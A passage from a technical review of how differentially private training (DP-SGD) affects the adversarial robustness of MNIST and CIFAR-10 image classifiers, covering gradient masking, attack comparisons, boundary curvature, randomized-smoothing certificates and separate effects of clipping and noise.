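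The success rates of PGD and the Boundary Attack are not directly comparable, because PGD used the ℓ∞ norm and the Boundary Attack used the ℓ2 norm. Some of the examples the Boundary Attack found may therefore lie outside the region PGD searched. This does not affect the comparison between 98.3% and 19.1%, since both come from the same attack and norm.

The results also show that the privacy budget does little to determine robustness. The custom networks with σ = 2 and C = 1 or 10 have the same privacy budget, because the budget does not depend on C. Yet the Boundary Attack succeeded within a distance of 1 on 22.6% of images for one network and 98.3% for the other.

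#### Private networks that resisted better

Some private networks were harder to fool than ordinary ones at a distance of 2. This was true of both architectures at all three noise levels with C = 1, and of the custom network with σ = 1.3 and C = 3, although Boenisch and colleagues do not mention that last case in their discussion.

On the custom network, the advantage with C = 1 was 9 to 12 percentage points. With 1,000 images per network, the standard error of such a difference is about two points, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain the advantage. The advantage on LeNet was only three or four points, which is less convincing. The figures also appear to come from one network per setting, so variation between training runs adds further uncertainty.

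At a distance of 1, however, every private network did worse than the ordinary one. On LeNet with C = 1, the gap was 9 to 13 points. On the custom network with σ = 1.3 and C = 1, it was only 2.5 points and could be due to chance. This network therefore had about as many easily fooled images as the ordinary one but fewer that could be fooled with a moderate change, and testing at a single distance would not have shown both results.

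This custom network was also at least about as robust as the ordinary one under PGD. Since the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, gave the same result, masking is not a good explanation for the network's robustness. However, the Boundary Attack moves along the decision boundary in small random steps and can get stuck if the boundary is irregular. On the LeNet with σ = 3 and C = 10, it succeeded on 91.5% of images within a distance of 1 but only 91.8% within 2. Either the network was much harder to fool on the remaining images, or the attack had failed on them.

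### Three networks with masked gradients

Boenisch and colleagues next searched for settings that would mask gradients while keeping fairly high accuracy. They presented three examples, m1, m2 and m3, all with the custom architecture and σ = 2. The last column of the table gives the ℓ2 change they reported was needed for the Carlini–Wagner attack to succeed on every image.

| Network | C | Epochs | Boundary Attack, within 1 | Boundary Attack, within 2 | Carlini–Wagner distance |
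|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary custom | – | 50 | 19.1% | 83.2% | 1.20 |
| m1 | 5 | 50 | 95.3% | 99.7% | 1.34 |
| m2 | 6 | 40 | 80.7% | 95.2% | 1.64 |
| m3 | 7 | 20 | 82.7% | 99.8% | 1.82 |

PGD's success rate against these networks stopped rising, even with more steps or radii up to 3. Every image has an adversarial example at a radius of 1, so when PGD failed at a larger radius, the attack had missed an example that existed. This is stronger evidence than the plateau at a radius of 0.3, where some images might have been safe.

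The Boundary Attack matched or exceeded PGD's success rates on these networks, which violates the criteria about access and gradients. An attack with no limit on the change to the input reached 100% success, so the networks satisfy the criterion about unbounded attacks. Boenisch and colleagues reported no one-step attack to compare with PGD.

By the same rough estimate as before, the accumulated noise on each weight is similar in all three settings, with a standard deviation of 0.22 for m1, 0.24 for m2 and 0.19 for m3. This fits Boenisch and colleagues' observation that a higher clipping norm can mask gradients with less noise or fewer epochs. But accumulated noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimate for σ = 1.3 and C = 10 is higher, at 0.28, and PGD eventually succeeded on every image for that network.

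#### Why the Carlini–Wagner distances are larger

The Boundary Attack fooled m1, m2 and m3 much more easily than it fooled the ordinary network. The Carlini–Wagner attack seems to show the opposite, since it needed larger changes to fool them. If the reported distance is the change needed to succeed on all images, the hardest image alone determines it, which would explain part of the disagreement. An attacker could fool m1 on 95% of images with a change of at most 1 and still need 1.34 for the hardest one.

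The published distances may be averages. Several of the adversarial images that the attack produced for m3 were completely black. A typical MNIST digit has an ℓ2 length of around 9, so erasing it requires a change of about that size, far more than 1.82. A few difficult images can raise an average substantially. If 95% of images needed a change of 0.9 and the other 5% needed a change of 9, the average would be 1.3.

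The black images also suggest that the Carlini–Wagner attack was working badly. It apparently missed adversarial examples much closer to the originals, since the Boundary Attack fooled m3 within a distance of 2 on 99.8% of images. Boenisch and colleagues noted that black images can appear when the only way to fool a network is to turn one class into another, but the Boundary Attack result rules that out as the general explanation here.

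The attack could miss closer adversarial examples because it also follows input gradients. Its loss compares the scores directly instead of using softmax probabilities, which avoids the rounding problem in the example above. But Croce and Hein point out that this loss still depends on the scale of the scores, so an extreme scale could mask its gradients too. The larger distances are therefore weak evidence that m1, m2 and m3 were robust.

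#### A misreported result

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) describes the result for m1 as one about membership inference, a privacy attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. It cites Boenisch and colleagues for examples in which DP-SGD raised the success of membership inference from 19% to 95%. The original figures, 19.1% and 95.3%, are success rates of the Boundary Attack within a distance of 1.

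The misreported version would mean that private training made a privacy attack far more successful. The passage in Cresswell's paper is about adversarial robustness, so the error may simply be a confusion of terms. Even with the attack correctly named, the comparison is not typical of private training, because Boenisch and colleagues chose m1 as an example of masked gradients.

### Transfer between private and ordinary networks

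Boenisch and colleagues also ran transfer attacks, which do not need the target network's gradients and so can succeed when those gradients are useless. The table shows the results for custom networks with σ = 1.3, using 40 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3.

| Clipping norm of the private network | Made on ordinary, tried on private | Made on private, tried on ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 79% |
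| 3 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 37% |
| 10 | 70% | 10% |

Boenisch and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples transfer better from ordinary networks to private ones than in the other direction. With PGD, this was true only at the two larger clipping norms. The rates were equal at C = 3, and at C = 1 examples transferred better from the private network.

Adversarial examples transferred much less often with the Carlini–Wagner attack. Those made on the ordinary network fooled private ones 4% to 10% of the time, while those made on private networks fooled the ordinary one at most 3% of the time. This attack makes the smallest change that works on one network, so its examples only just cross that network's decision boundary and may not cross another's. The attack also tended to make smaller changes on private networks, which could explain some of the difference between the two rates.

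Adversarial examples transferred well between some private networks. Those made with PGD on the network with C = 1 fooled the other private networks 86% to 92% of the time, compared with 60% to 70% for examples made on the ordinary network. Private networks seem to share weaknesses, at least when they have the same architecture and noise multiplier. An attacker who cannot inspect a private network might therefore have more success training a private substitute than an ordinary one.

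None of this shows masking, however. The experiment left out the networks with σ = 2 or 3 on which PGD had stalled. Direct PGD attacks succeeded on at least 99% of images for every network tested, a higher rate than any transferred examples achieved. Boenisch and colleagues wrote that the networks with plateaus seemed the most vulnerable to transfer, but their published comparison contains only networks with σ = 1.3.

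They did test transfer to m1, m2 and m3, using the Carlini–Wagner attack. Examples made on ordinary networks fooled these three in 17% to 24% of cases, more often than they fooled the other private networks. Examples rarely transferred among the three (0% to 10% of cases). Direct Carlini–Wagner attacks succeeded every time, so these results do not clearly violate the transfer criterion either. The Boundary Attack provides much better evidence of masking.

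### Gradients inside the networks

For a more direct check, Boenisch and colleagues measured gradients at the first fully connected layer after the convolutional ones, using a batch of test images. In the ordinary networks, the gradients ranged from about −10 to 10. In the private custom networks, the range grew with the clipping norm C and reached about −200 to 200 at C = 10. For m1, m2 and m3, some gradients were in the hundreds or close to 1,000. The trend was weaker in the private LeNets.

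Private networks also had a larger share of gradients that were exactly zero. In the custom networks, this share increased with the clipping norm. Most of the gradients in m1, m2 and m3 were zero, and the rest were extremely large. In the LeNets, the share differed little between privacy settings, which fits the absence of plateaus there.

A network with very large scores could produce many zero gradients and a few huge ones in the same batch. In the formula for the two-class example, p_wrong is almost zero for an image that the network classifies correctly with great confidence, so the gradient vanishes. For an image that it confidently gets wrong, p_wrong is close to one and the gradient grows with the scale of the scores.

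The measurements do not prove this explanation. ReLU units produce zero gradients whenever their input is negative, so every ReLU network has some. If noisy training left many units permanently inactive, the share of zeros would rise even without rounding. Reporting the scores, or the correct class's lead, would help separate the two explanations.

Another limitation is that the measurement was taken at the first dense layer, while attacks follow the gradient at the input, two convolutional layers earlier. We cannot infer from a range of ±200 in the dense layer how large the input gradient is or how many of its components are zero. Even large input gradients would not stop PGD, because it uses only their signs. Boenisch and colleagues suggest that large gradients may instead help explain why private networks are vulnerable, since a small change to the input then has a large effect on the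 loss.

They also compared the adversarial images by eye. PGD's changes formed connected patches on the ordinary network but looked increasingly like random noise on more private networks. This is consistent with PGD having little gradient to follow and staying near a random starting point, but a few example images can't establish that.

### Attacks tailored to private networks

Boenisch and colleagues used standard methods, namely the Boundary Attack, the Carlini–Wagner attack and transfer attacks, and did not design an attack for the private networks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls such adaptive attacks the most important part of testing a defence, because existing attacks have default settings that suit existing networks. One successful attack is enough to show that a network is vulnerable, so the results for C = 10 stand without an adaptive attack. The apparent robustness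 of the networks with C = 1 is less certain, since an adaptive attack might find examples that the standard ones missed.

When PGD stalls on a network, an obvious first test is to divide the network's scores by a constant and run the attack again. If the attack's success rate rises to 100%, the scale of the scores probably caused the plateau. If the rate doesn't change, the problem is probably deeper in the network.

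The loss that Croce and Hein designed makes it unnecessary to guess the constant. For a correct class y, it is

−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose the scores are 7, 2 and −3, with the first class correct. The loss is −5/10 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 22 gives 154, 44 and −66, and the loss is −110/220, which is again −0.5. Its input gradient stays the same too, so an attacker still has a direction to follow.

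This loss would not help if inactive units inside the network block the gradient before it reaches the pixels. AutoAttack also covers that possibility because it includes Square Attack, which uses scores but no gradients. Running AutoAttack in the ℓ∞ norm would also allow a fair comparison with PGD, since both would search the same region. The 2021 Boundary Attack results do not allow such a comparison.

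No later study appears to have retested the 2021 networks with AutoAttack or a tailored attack. Bu and Zhang used APGD, one component of AutoAttack, on other private networks, but those networks were trained with a clipping norm of 0.1, far from the settings that caused plateaus. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) systematically tests seven privacy defences against adversarial examples. These defences aim to prevent attackers from reconstructing training images, and DP-SGD is not among them. For three of the defences, better protection correlated almost perfectly with lower robust accuracy, so a trade-off between privacy and robustness can also arise without clipping or gradient noise.

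The cause of the plateaus that Tursynbek and colleagues found in 2020 also remains untested. Boenisch and colleagues attribute them to gradient masking and say they came from PGD attacks on a custom network, but the 2020 paper reports them for FGSM attacks on a LeNet. The LeNet from 2021 showed no plateau under PGD. Masking is plausible, particularly because the plateau rose with the clipping norm, but FGSM can also fail because it takes one long step and overshoots nearby adversarial examples. Running the Boundary Attack on the 2020 networks would test whether the images on the plateau were really safe.

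## Decision boundaries and certified radii measured in trained models

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, so several groups have also measured properties of the trained networks. They estimated the distance from test images to the decision boundary and the curvature of the loss around those images. They also computed certified radii, which are distances within which a prediction provably stays the same with high probability.

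### Distance to the linearised boundary

Let z_y be a network's score for the correct class of an image and z_k its score for another class. The margin is m = z_y − z_k, and the boundary between the two classes lies where m = 0. A small change δ to the pixels changes the margin by about ∇m · δ, where ∇m is the derivative of the margin with respect to the pixels. A change of ℓ2 length r can therefore lower the margin by at most about r‖∇m‖₂, and the attacker needs a length of roughly

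|z_y − z_k| / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₂

to reach the boundary. For the ℓ∞ distance, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, because the attacker can move every pixel by the full amount. The smallest value over all wrong classes is the estimated distance to the nearest boundary.

For example, a two-pixel image might have a margin of 6 and a margin gradient of (3, 4). The gradient has length 5 and its components sum to 7, so the boundary is about 6/5 = 1.2 away in the ℓ2 norm and 6/7 ≈ 0.86 away in the ℓ∞ norm.

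The estimate is exact for a linear classifier. In a neural network, the gradient can change between the input and the boundary, so the true boundary may be nearer or farther than estimated. The formula comes from DeepFool, an attack that repeats the calculation from each new point until the label changes.

Tursynbek and colleagues applied the formula to all MNIST test images, using the two LeNets they had attacked with PGD. The mean ℓ2 distance was 1.965 for the ordinary network and 1.654 for the private one, a drop of 16%. The mean ℓ∞ distance fell by 15%, from 0.154 to 0.131.

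These distances agree well with the PGD results. Linear interpolation between the accuracies at γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.2 gives the radius at which each network would lose half of its correct answers. This radius is about 0.144 for the ordinary network and 0.122 for the private one, also a 15% difference. The two methods aren't fully independent, since both use input gradients. Like Croce and Hein's loss, the distance estimate does not depend on the scale of the scores, so it avoids one cause of masking. But the estimate would be far too large if inactive units blocked the gradient inside the network.

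For CIFAR-10, Tursynbek and colleagues reported that the mean ℓ∞ distance fell from 0.268 to 0.238 and the mean ℓ2 distance from 0.178 to 0.158. These figures cannot both be nearest distances to the same boundary, because the largest change to any single pixel value (ℓ∞) never exceeds the Euclidean length of the whole change (ℓ2). Swapped labels are an unlikely explanation, because the ratio between the two distances would then be only 1.5, compared with about 13 on MNIST. A ratio that low would suggest that two or three of the 3,072 pixel values accounted for almost the whole gradient.

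Both CIFAR-10 distances fell by 11%, and that percentage would still be correct if the error were a constant factor in each norm. The drop is still weaker evidence than the MNIST result, because the formula uses the absolute value of the margin and so gives misclassified images positive distances too. The private network misclassified about 30% of test images and the ordinary one 19%, enough to affect the averages if they include all test images.

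### Curvature of the loss around an image

Tursynbek and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss using the input Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Each eigenvalue gives the curvature along one direction in pixel space, and a large eigenvalue means that the gradient changes quickly as the image moves in that direction.

They computed the eigenvalues at 100 random test images. On MNIST, the private network's largest eigenvalue was about 100 times the ordinary network's. On CIFAR-10, the private network had the higher top eigenvalue but not higher values throughout the top ten. They concluded that private training had produced more curved decision boundaries, citing earlier work that linked robustness to flatter boundaries.

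That conclusion doesn't follow from the eigenvalues alone, because the loss can curve even where the boundary is perfectly flat. With two classes, a margin m and a wrong-class probability p = 1/(1 + eᵐ), the input Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is

H = p(1 − p) ∇m∇mᵀ − p∇²m.

Only the second term involves the curvature of the scores. In a network with ReLU units and max-pooling, such as the LeNets here, the scores are piecewise linear, so ∇²m is zero almost everywhere. Exact differentiation then leaves only the first term, whose single non-zero eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖∇m‖₂². This eigenvalue depends on the network's confidence and the size of the gradient, not on the curvature of the decision boundary. Estimating the Hessian from gradients at nearby points could pick up some of the bends where the linear pieces meet.

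Rescaling the scores can greatly change this eigenvalue. Suppose an image has a margin of 10 and a gradient of length 10, so that the boundary is at a distance of 1. Then p(1 − p) is about 0.000045 and the eigenvalue is 0.0045. Dividing all scores by 5 reduces the margin and the gradient length to 2 but leaves every prediction and the boundary unchanged. Then p(1 − p) rises to 0.105 and the eigenvalue to 0.42, more than 90 times its previous value. Closer to the boundary, larger scores can instead raise the eigenvalue.

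The hundredfold difference on MNIST could therefore arise because the private network was less confident, even if the two networks' boundaries had the same shape. Tursynbek and colleagues did not report the scores or confidence levels needed to check this. In their published cross-sections through individual test images, the private network's boundary looks more curved, but a few images cannot establish a general difference.

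Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the curvature of the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two classes have equal scores. Rescaling the scores does not move this set, so it cannot change the measured curvature. They checked their method on spheres, whose curvature is known. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, where every curvature should be 0.1, the method was accurate to many decimal places, while two earlier formulas based on second derivatives were off by 0.01 and about 150,000.

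Paiton and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Adversarial training moved the decision boundary farther from test images and made it flatter, and the training method mattered more than the architecture or test accuracy. This supports the link between curvature and vulnerability that Tursynbek and colleagues relied on. However, Paiton and colleagues tested no private networks, so it remains unknown whether DP-SGD makes boundaries more curved. Their method needs smooth activation functions, which private training can also use.

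### Large gradients and large margins

Researchers often cite large gradients or large weights as a reason to expect private networks to be vulnerable. Xu and Chen, for example, argue that privacy noise makes the weights grow during training, and that larger weights increase the effect of an adversarial input change on the network's units.

This argument leaves out the margin. A network with a margin of 5 and a margin gradient of length 2.5 has an estimated boundary distance of 2. A network with a margin of 60 and a gradient of length 20 has an estimated distance of 3, even though its gradient is eight times as large. Each small step changes the second network's scores more, but an attacker has to overcome a margin twelve times as large.

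The effect of larger weights on the distance to the boundary also depends on how much they raise the score. For a linear classifier with weights (1, 0), an image (1, 0) and the boundary at a score of zero, the score is 1 and the gradient has length 1, so the distance is 1. Multiplying both weights by 10 leaves the distance unchanged. But if noise changes the weights to (1, 1), the score stays at 1 while the gradient's length grows to 1.41, and the distance falls to 0.71. Weights of (10, 1) are much larger, but the distance is 0.995 because the score also rises, to 10.

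Noise therefore makes a network less robust if it increases the gradient without a matching increase in the margin. Xu and Chen come closer to describing this condition when they argue, elsewhere in their explanation, that noisy training leads a network to learn patterns unrelated to the class. The large gradients that Boenisch and colleagues measured inside private networks do not by themselves show that those networks were vulnerable, since their margins may also have been large. Their Boundary Attack results do not depend on inferring vulnerability from gradient size.

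If the gradient is bounded everywhere, the distance estimate becomes a guarantee. A function is ℓ-Lipschitz if changing its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than ℓd. For such a classifier, no change shorter than (z_top − z_second) / (ℓ√2) can alter the prediction, where z_top and z_second are the two highest scores. If these scores differ by 1 and ℓ = 1, the guaranteed radius is about 0.71.

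In *DP-SGD Without Clipping*, Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023) trained networks with both this kind of certificate and a privacy guarantee. They constrained every layer so that its output could not change too quickly as its input changed. If the inputs are bounded, this also limits the gradient with respect to the weights, so they could add privacy noise without clipping each example's gradient. On CIFAR-10, they found settings that combined privacy, accuracy and certified robustness to different degrees, and concluded that privacy and robust decisions are not necessarily opposed. Ordinary DP-SGD does not constrain the layers this way, so their certificates do not apply to networks trained with it.

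### Loss curvature with respect to the weights

The claim about curved boundaries also comes from *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (Hayes, Balle and Kumar, 2022). Wu and colleagues cite this paper for the statement that private training can make decision boundaries less smooth, and Cresswell later repeated the statement. But Hayes and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, not with respect to the pixels that an attacker changes.

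Their analysis concerns a logistic regression model, a linear classifier, trained to resist input changes up to a radius γ. At the best weights θ*, the Hessian with respect to the weights has eigenvalues of zero and

γ / (2‖θ*‖).

Larger training perturbations and smaller weights therefore both make the loss more curved. Hayes and colleagues assume that a smaller clipping norm leads to smaller weights, and thus to more curvature. They write in the abstract that perturbation size and clipping norm "both increase the curvature", which reads as if a larger clipping norm increases it, but the derivation and experiments in the paper's body show that a smaller one does.

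The analysis was tested on 2,500 logistic regression models trained on MNIST with different clipping norms and training perturbations, without privacy noise. The largest eigenvalue was lowest for models with a large clipping norm and a small perturbation. In another 2,500 models trained with privacy noise, this eigenvalue was lowest with a small perturbation and a large privacy budget. Models with lower eigenvalues also tended to have higher test accuracy.

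The more private models had more curvature, so the formula does not explain the effect of noise. Hayes and colleagues argue that noise increases the expected size of the weights, which by their formula should reduce curvature. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the formula describes the best weights, which noisy training may never reach.

These experiments cannot show that private training makes decision boundaries less smooth. In logistic regression, each class score is a linear function of the pixels, so the boundary between any two classes is flat at every clipping norm and privacy budget. Hayes and colleagues also ran 100-step PGD on convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They described the private networks' robustness curves as shifted versions of the non-private ones but did not measure the shape of the boundaries.

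In *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy*, Hussain and Fang (2025) found that private training usually produced a flatter loss with respect to the weights than ordinary training did, especially at low learning rates. They tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian while training a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the whole training set at every step, C = 3, and privacy budgets of 16, 32 and 64. At the highest learning rate, private gradient descent with the two larger budgets settled at a higher curvature than theory predicts for ordinary training.

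In Hussain and Fang's experiments, more privacy meant less curvature, the opposite of the trend that Hayes and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and loss functions. Many of Hussain and Fang's private runs were also still converging when training ended, and they suggest that curvature might have kept rising with longer training.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with certified radii. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common class. Let τ be the standard deviation of this noise, which is separate from the noise that DP-SGD adds during training. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. The prediction of the smoothed classifier cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

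r = (τ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula follows from a worst-case calculation. Moving an image by a distance r moves all its noisy copies by r. This can lower the probability of the top class to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/τ) and raise that of the runner-up to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/τ). The certified radius is the distance at which these two bounds are equal.

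With τ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is about −1.28, so the radius is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the radius would be only 0.06.

A larger τ gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but also makes the images harder to recognise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, notes that too little noise gives a weak certificate and too much destroys the information about the class.

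The exact probabilities are unknown in practice, so Wu and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to choose the top class and 10,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability, with a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, this bound is about 0.9993, so no certified radius can exceed about 3.2τ.

Gradient masking cannot inflate these certificates, because they depend only on the labels the network gives to noisy copies of the input, not on its input gradients. Each certificate holds against every attack within its radius, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

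A low certificate, however, does not prove that a network is vulnerable, because the formula assumes the worst arrangement of classes that fits the measured probabilities. With two classes, the worst case is a flat boundary, for which r is exactly the distance from the image to the boundary. With other shapes, the smoothed classifier's boundary can be farther away than r.

The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. A network that resists small adversarial changes may still fail on the much larger random noise used for smoothing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with τ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 length of 7 on an MNIST image, compared with about 9 for the digit. Proving that no change of length 0.25 alters the prediction therefore requires a network that recognises digits under noise about 28 times as long.

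### Certified accuracy of private networks

In the 2024 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to ordinary networks and to private ones with ε = 3. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer on CIFAR-10. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.25. The networks in the last column also trained on noisy copies of the images.

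| Data | Smoothing noise τ | Ordinary | DP-SGD | DP-SGD with noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 83.6% | 88.3% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 31.8% | 50.0% | 94.7% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 10.7% | 10.4% | 85.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 55.5% | 53.2% | 75.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 | 34.9% | 29.8% | 73.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.0 | 21.2% | 13.5% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 9.5% | 3.3% | 41.8% |
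| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 9.7% | 9.8% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 9.7% | 5.9% | 25.4% |

On MNIST, plain DP-SGD gave higher certified accuracy than ordinary training at the two lower noise levels, although its clean accuracy was one point lower. On Fashion-MNIST, it gave lower certified accuracy at all three noise levels. At the lowest, τ = 0.25, the private network's lower clean accuracy can explain the gap, since certified accuracy was 62% of clean accuracy for both networks. At the higher noise levels, the private network's certified accuracy was a smaller fraction of its clean accuracy than the non-private network's was. Wu and colleagues concluded that DP-SGD does not always lead to worse certified robustness than non-private training.

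The CIFAR-10 results for the ordinary and plain DP-SGD networks show little about which is more robust. Their certified accuracies were 9.5% and 3.3%, both below the 10% that a classifier would get by giving every image the same label. The networks recognised clean images well, with accuracies of 94.79% and 89.74%, but failed on noisy ones. The difference in certified accuracy may only reflect which wrong labels they gave to noisy images.

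The average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero, can mislead in the same way. At τ = 1, a classifier that always gave the same label could have a radius of 3.2 on the tenth of the images it got right, for an average of about 0.32. On Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary network averaged 0.342 and the private one 0.338, barely above this level. Training with noisy copies raised the average to 1.101.

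Plain DP-SGD does not train on noisy images. Wu and colleagues added them by averaging each example's gradient with those of one or two noisy copies before clipping. Each record still contributes at most the clipping bound C to the sum, so the privacy guarantee does not change. The improvement was large on every dataset, and more elaborate methods, including adversarial training, added little.

Ordinary training does not use noisy copies either, and Wu and colleagues did not report results for an ordinary network trained on them. Their results therefore show that noisy copies help private networks, but not how much privacy reduces certified robustness when both kinds of network train on them.

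They also tested a DP-SGD variant whose clipping method improves convergence. It slightly raised clean accuracy on all three datasets, but certified accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell at every noise level. The small improvement in convergence evidently did not make up for the lack of noisy training images.

### Gradients, curvature and certified radii of individual images

To see why some images had larger certified radii than others, Wu and colleagues measured three quantities for each test image:

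- **Input gradient norm:** the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
- **Input Hessian norm:** the size of the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian with respect to the pixels, ignoring its sign.
- **Local Lipschitz constant:** the greatest change in the output of the network's penultimate layer, relative to the size of the change in the image, that a PGD search could find nearby.

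Most images had smaller gradients in the private MNIST networks than in the ordinary ones, but the distribution for the private networks had a second peak at very large gradients. Wu and colleagues attribute this peak to clipping, which reduces the influence of difficult examples during training, so the network never learns them properly. High confidence could also contribute, as it could to the mix of zero and very large gradients that Boenisch and colleagues found.

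The distribution of Hessian norms for the private networks also had two peaks, which is another possible explanation for the hundredfold difference reported by Tursynbek and colleagues. If they averaged the eigenvalues over their 100 images, a few extreme values could account for most of the difference, even if the private network's loss was no more curved around a typical image.

Within each training method, images with larger certified radii tended to have lower values of all three quantities. The relationship was roughly linear on a logarithmic scale. In the private networks, it was closest for the local Lipschitz constant. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. A smaller Lipschitz constant in the original classifier makes the smoothed classifier change more slowly, which allows a larger certified radius.

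The margin may explain part of the correlation with gradients and curvature. An image with a large margin has a low wrong-class probability, which shrinks the gradient and Hessian of the loss. It is also more likely to keep its label under noise. The loss gradient, curvature and label stability under noise would then be related even if the margin's gradient were the same for every image.

Comparisons between training methods show more clearly that gradient size alone does not determine robustness. One method trained networks on noisy copies of the images and also penalised differences between their outputs for the original and noisy images. These networks had much larger input gradients and Hessian norms than the other noise-trained private networks, but lower local Lipschitz constants. Their certified accuracy on MNIST at τ = 0.5 was 94.6%, compared with 94.7% for training on noisy copies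 alone. They also had the highest accuracy under FGSM, although a one-step attack is a weak test.

The local Lipschitz constant has a similar limitation when used to compare networks, because it depends on the scale of the penultimate layer's output. Doubling that output and halving the final layer's weights would double the constant without changing any prediction. Dividing the image's margin by a local Lipschitz constant for the final scores would remove this dependence.

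## Clipping and noise varied separately

Either the clipping or the noise in DP-SGD could make a network more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Raising the clipping norm C should help if clipping is the cause, but should make the problem worse if noise is, because the noise has standard deviation σC.

### Why varying C alone is ambiguous

Raising the clipping threshold C at a fixed noise multiplier σ loosens the clipping and adds noise at the same time. With σ = 1.3 and C = 1, a gradient of length 5 loses 80% of its length and the noise has standard deviation 1.3. With C = 5, the gradient keeps its full length, but the standard deviation rises to 6.5. A change in robustness between these settings could come from either the looser clipping or the added noise.

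The same ambiguity affects work on accuracy. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) compares several clipping norms on MNIST at ε = 8.33. Accuracy neither rose nor fell steadily with C, because raising C reduces clipping but increases the noise. *Deep Learning under Fractional-Order Differential Privacy* (2026) describes an experiment with C between 0.5 and 2 at fixed σ as isolating the effect of clipping, but the standard deviation of the noise quadruples over that range. Neither paper measures adversarial robustness.

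### Clipping at a fixed noise level

In 2020, Tursynbek and colleagues tried to separate the effects of clipping and noise in MNIST networks attacked with FGSM. Raising σ made accuracy fall faster as the attack radius grew, and so did raising C at fixed σ. They then set the noise's standard deviation to σ instead of σC, so that C affected only the clipping. With this change, a smaller C made the networks less robust, which suggests that the added noise caused the harm from a larger C in the earlier comparison.

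This experiment does not fully isolate clipping, however. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, B the batch size and η the learning rate. If every gradient in a batch is longer than C, clipping replaces each one with C·uᵢ, where uᵢ is a vector of length 1. The update is then

−(η/B)(C Σuᵢ + s z) = −(ηC/B)(Σuᵢ + (s/C) z),

where z is standard Gaussian noise. Halving C at fixed s has the same effect as halving the learning rate and doubling the noise relative to the gradients. The tightly clipped networks therefore took shorter and noisier steps, and either could have made them less robust. They were also more private, because the privacy budget depends on s/C.

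The same group's results on corrupted digits also suggest that the amount of noise matters. With C = 1, average accuracy on MNIST-C fell from 77.42% at σ = 0.7 to 74.73% at σ = 1.3 and 73.52% at σ = 1.5. With C = 1.2 and σ = 1.3, it was 73.77%. The last two networks had similar accuracy and almost the same noise (σC = 1.5 and 1.56), although they differed in both σ and C. Clean accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across the four networks.

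### Clipping without noise

Setting σ to zero removes the noise and, with it, the privacy guarantee. Boenisch and colleagues included networks trained this way in their 2021 experiments. The table shows the Carlini–Wagner distance (larger means more robust) and the Boundary Attack's success rate within ℓ2 distances of 1 and 2 (lower means more robust).

| Network | Training | Carlini–Wagner distance | Boundary Attack, within 1 | Boundary Attack, within 2 |
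|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Ordinary | 1.21 | 27.5% | 79.4% |
| LeNet | Clipped, C = 10 | 1.12 | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| LeNet | Clipped, C = 1 | 1.11 | 38.0% | 71.3% |
| Custom | Ordinary | 1.20 | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| Custom | Clipped, C = 10 | 1.38 | 17.0% | 71.7% |
| Custom | Clipped, C = 1 | 1.41 | 19.5% | 65.2% |

By the Carlini–Wagner measure, clipping at C = 1 made LeNet 8% less robust and the custom network about 18% more robust. Boundary Attack results support the improvement on the custom network, where the attack's success rate within a distance of 2 fell by 18 percentage points. On LeNet, the attack succeeded on more images within a distance of 1 but on fewer within 2.

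Tightening the clipping norm from 10 to 1 did little harm to robustness on either architecture. The Carlini–Wagner distances hardly changed, and the Boundary Attack's success rate within a distance of 2 fell by six or seven percentage points. This contrasts with the 2020 finding that tighter clipping lowers robustness. The 2020 networks may have become less robust because the noise grew relative to their clipped gradients. That would explain the difference, since the networks here were trained without noise.

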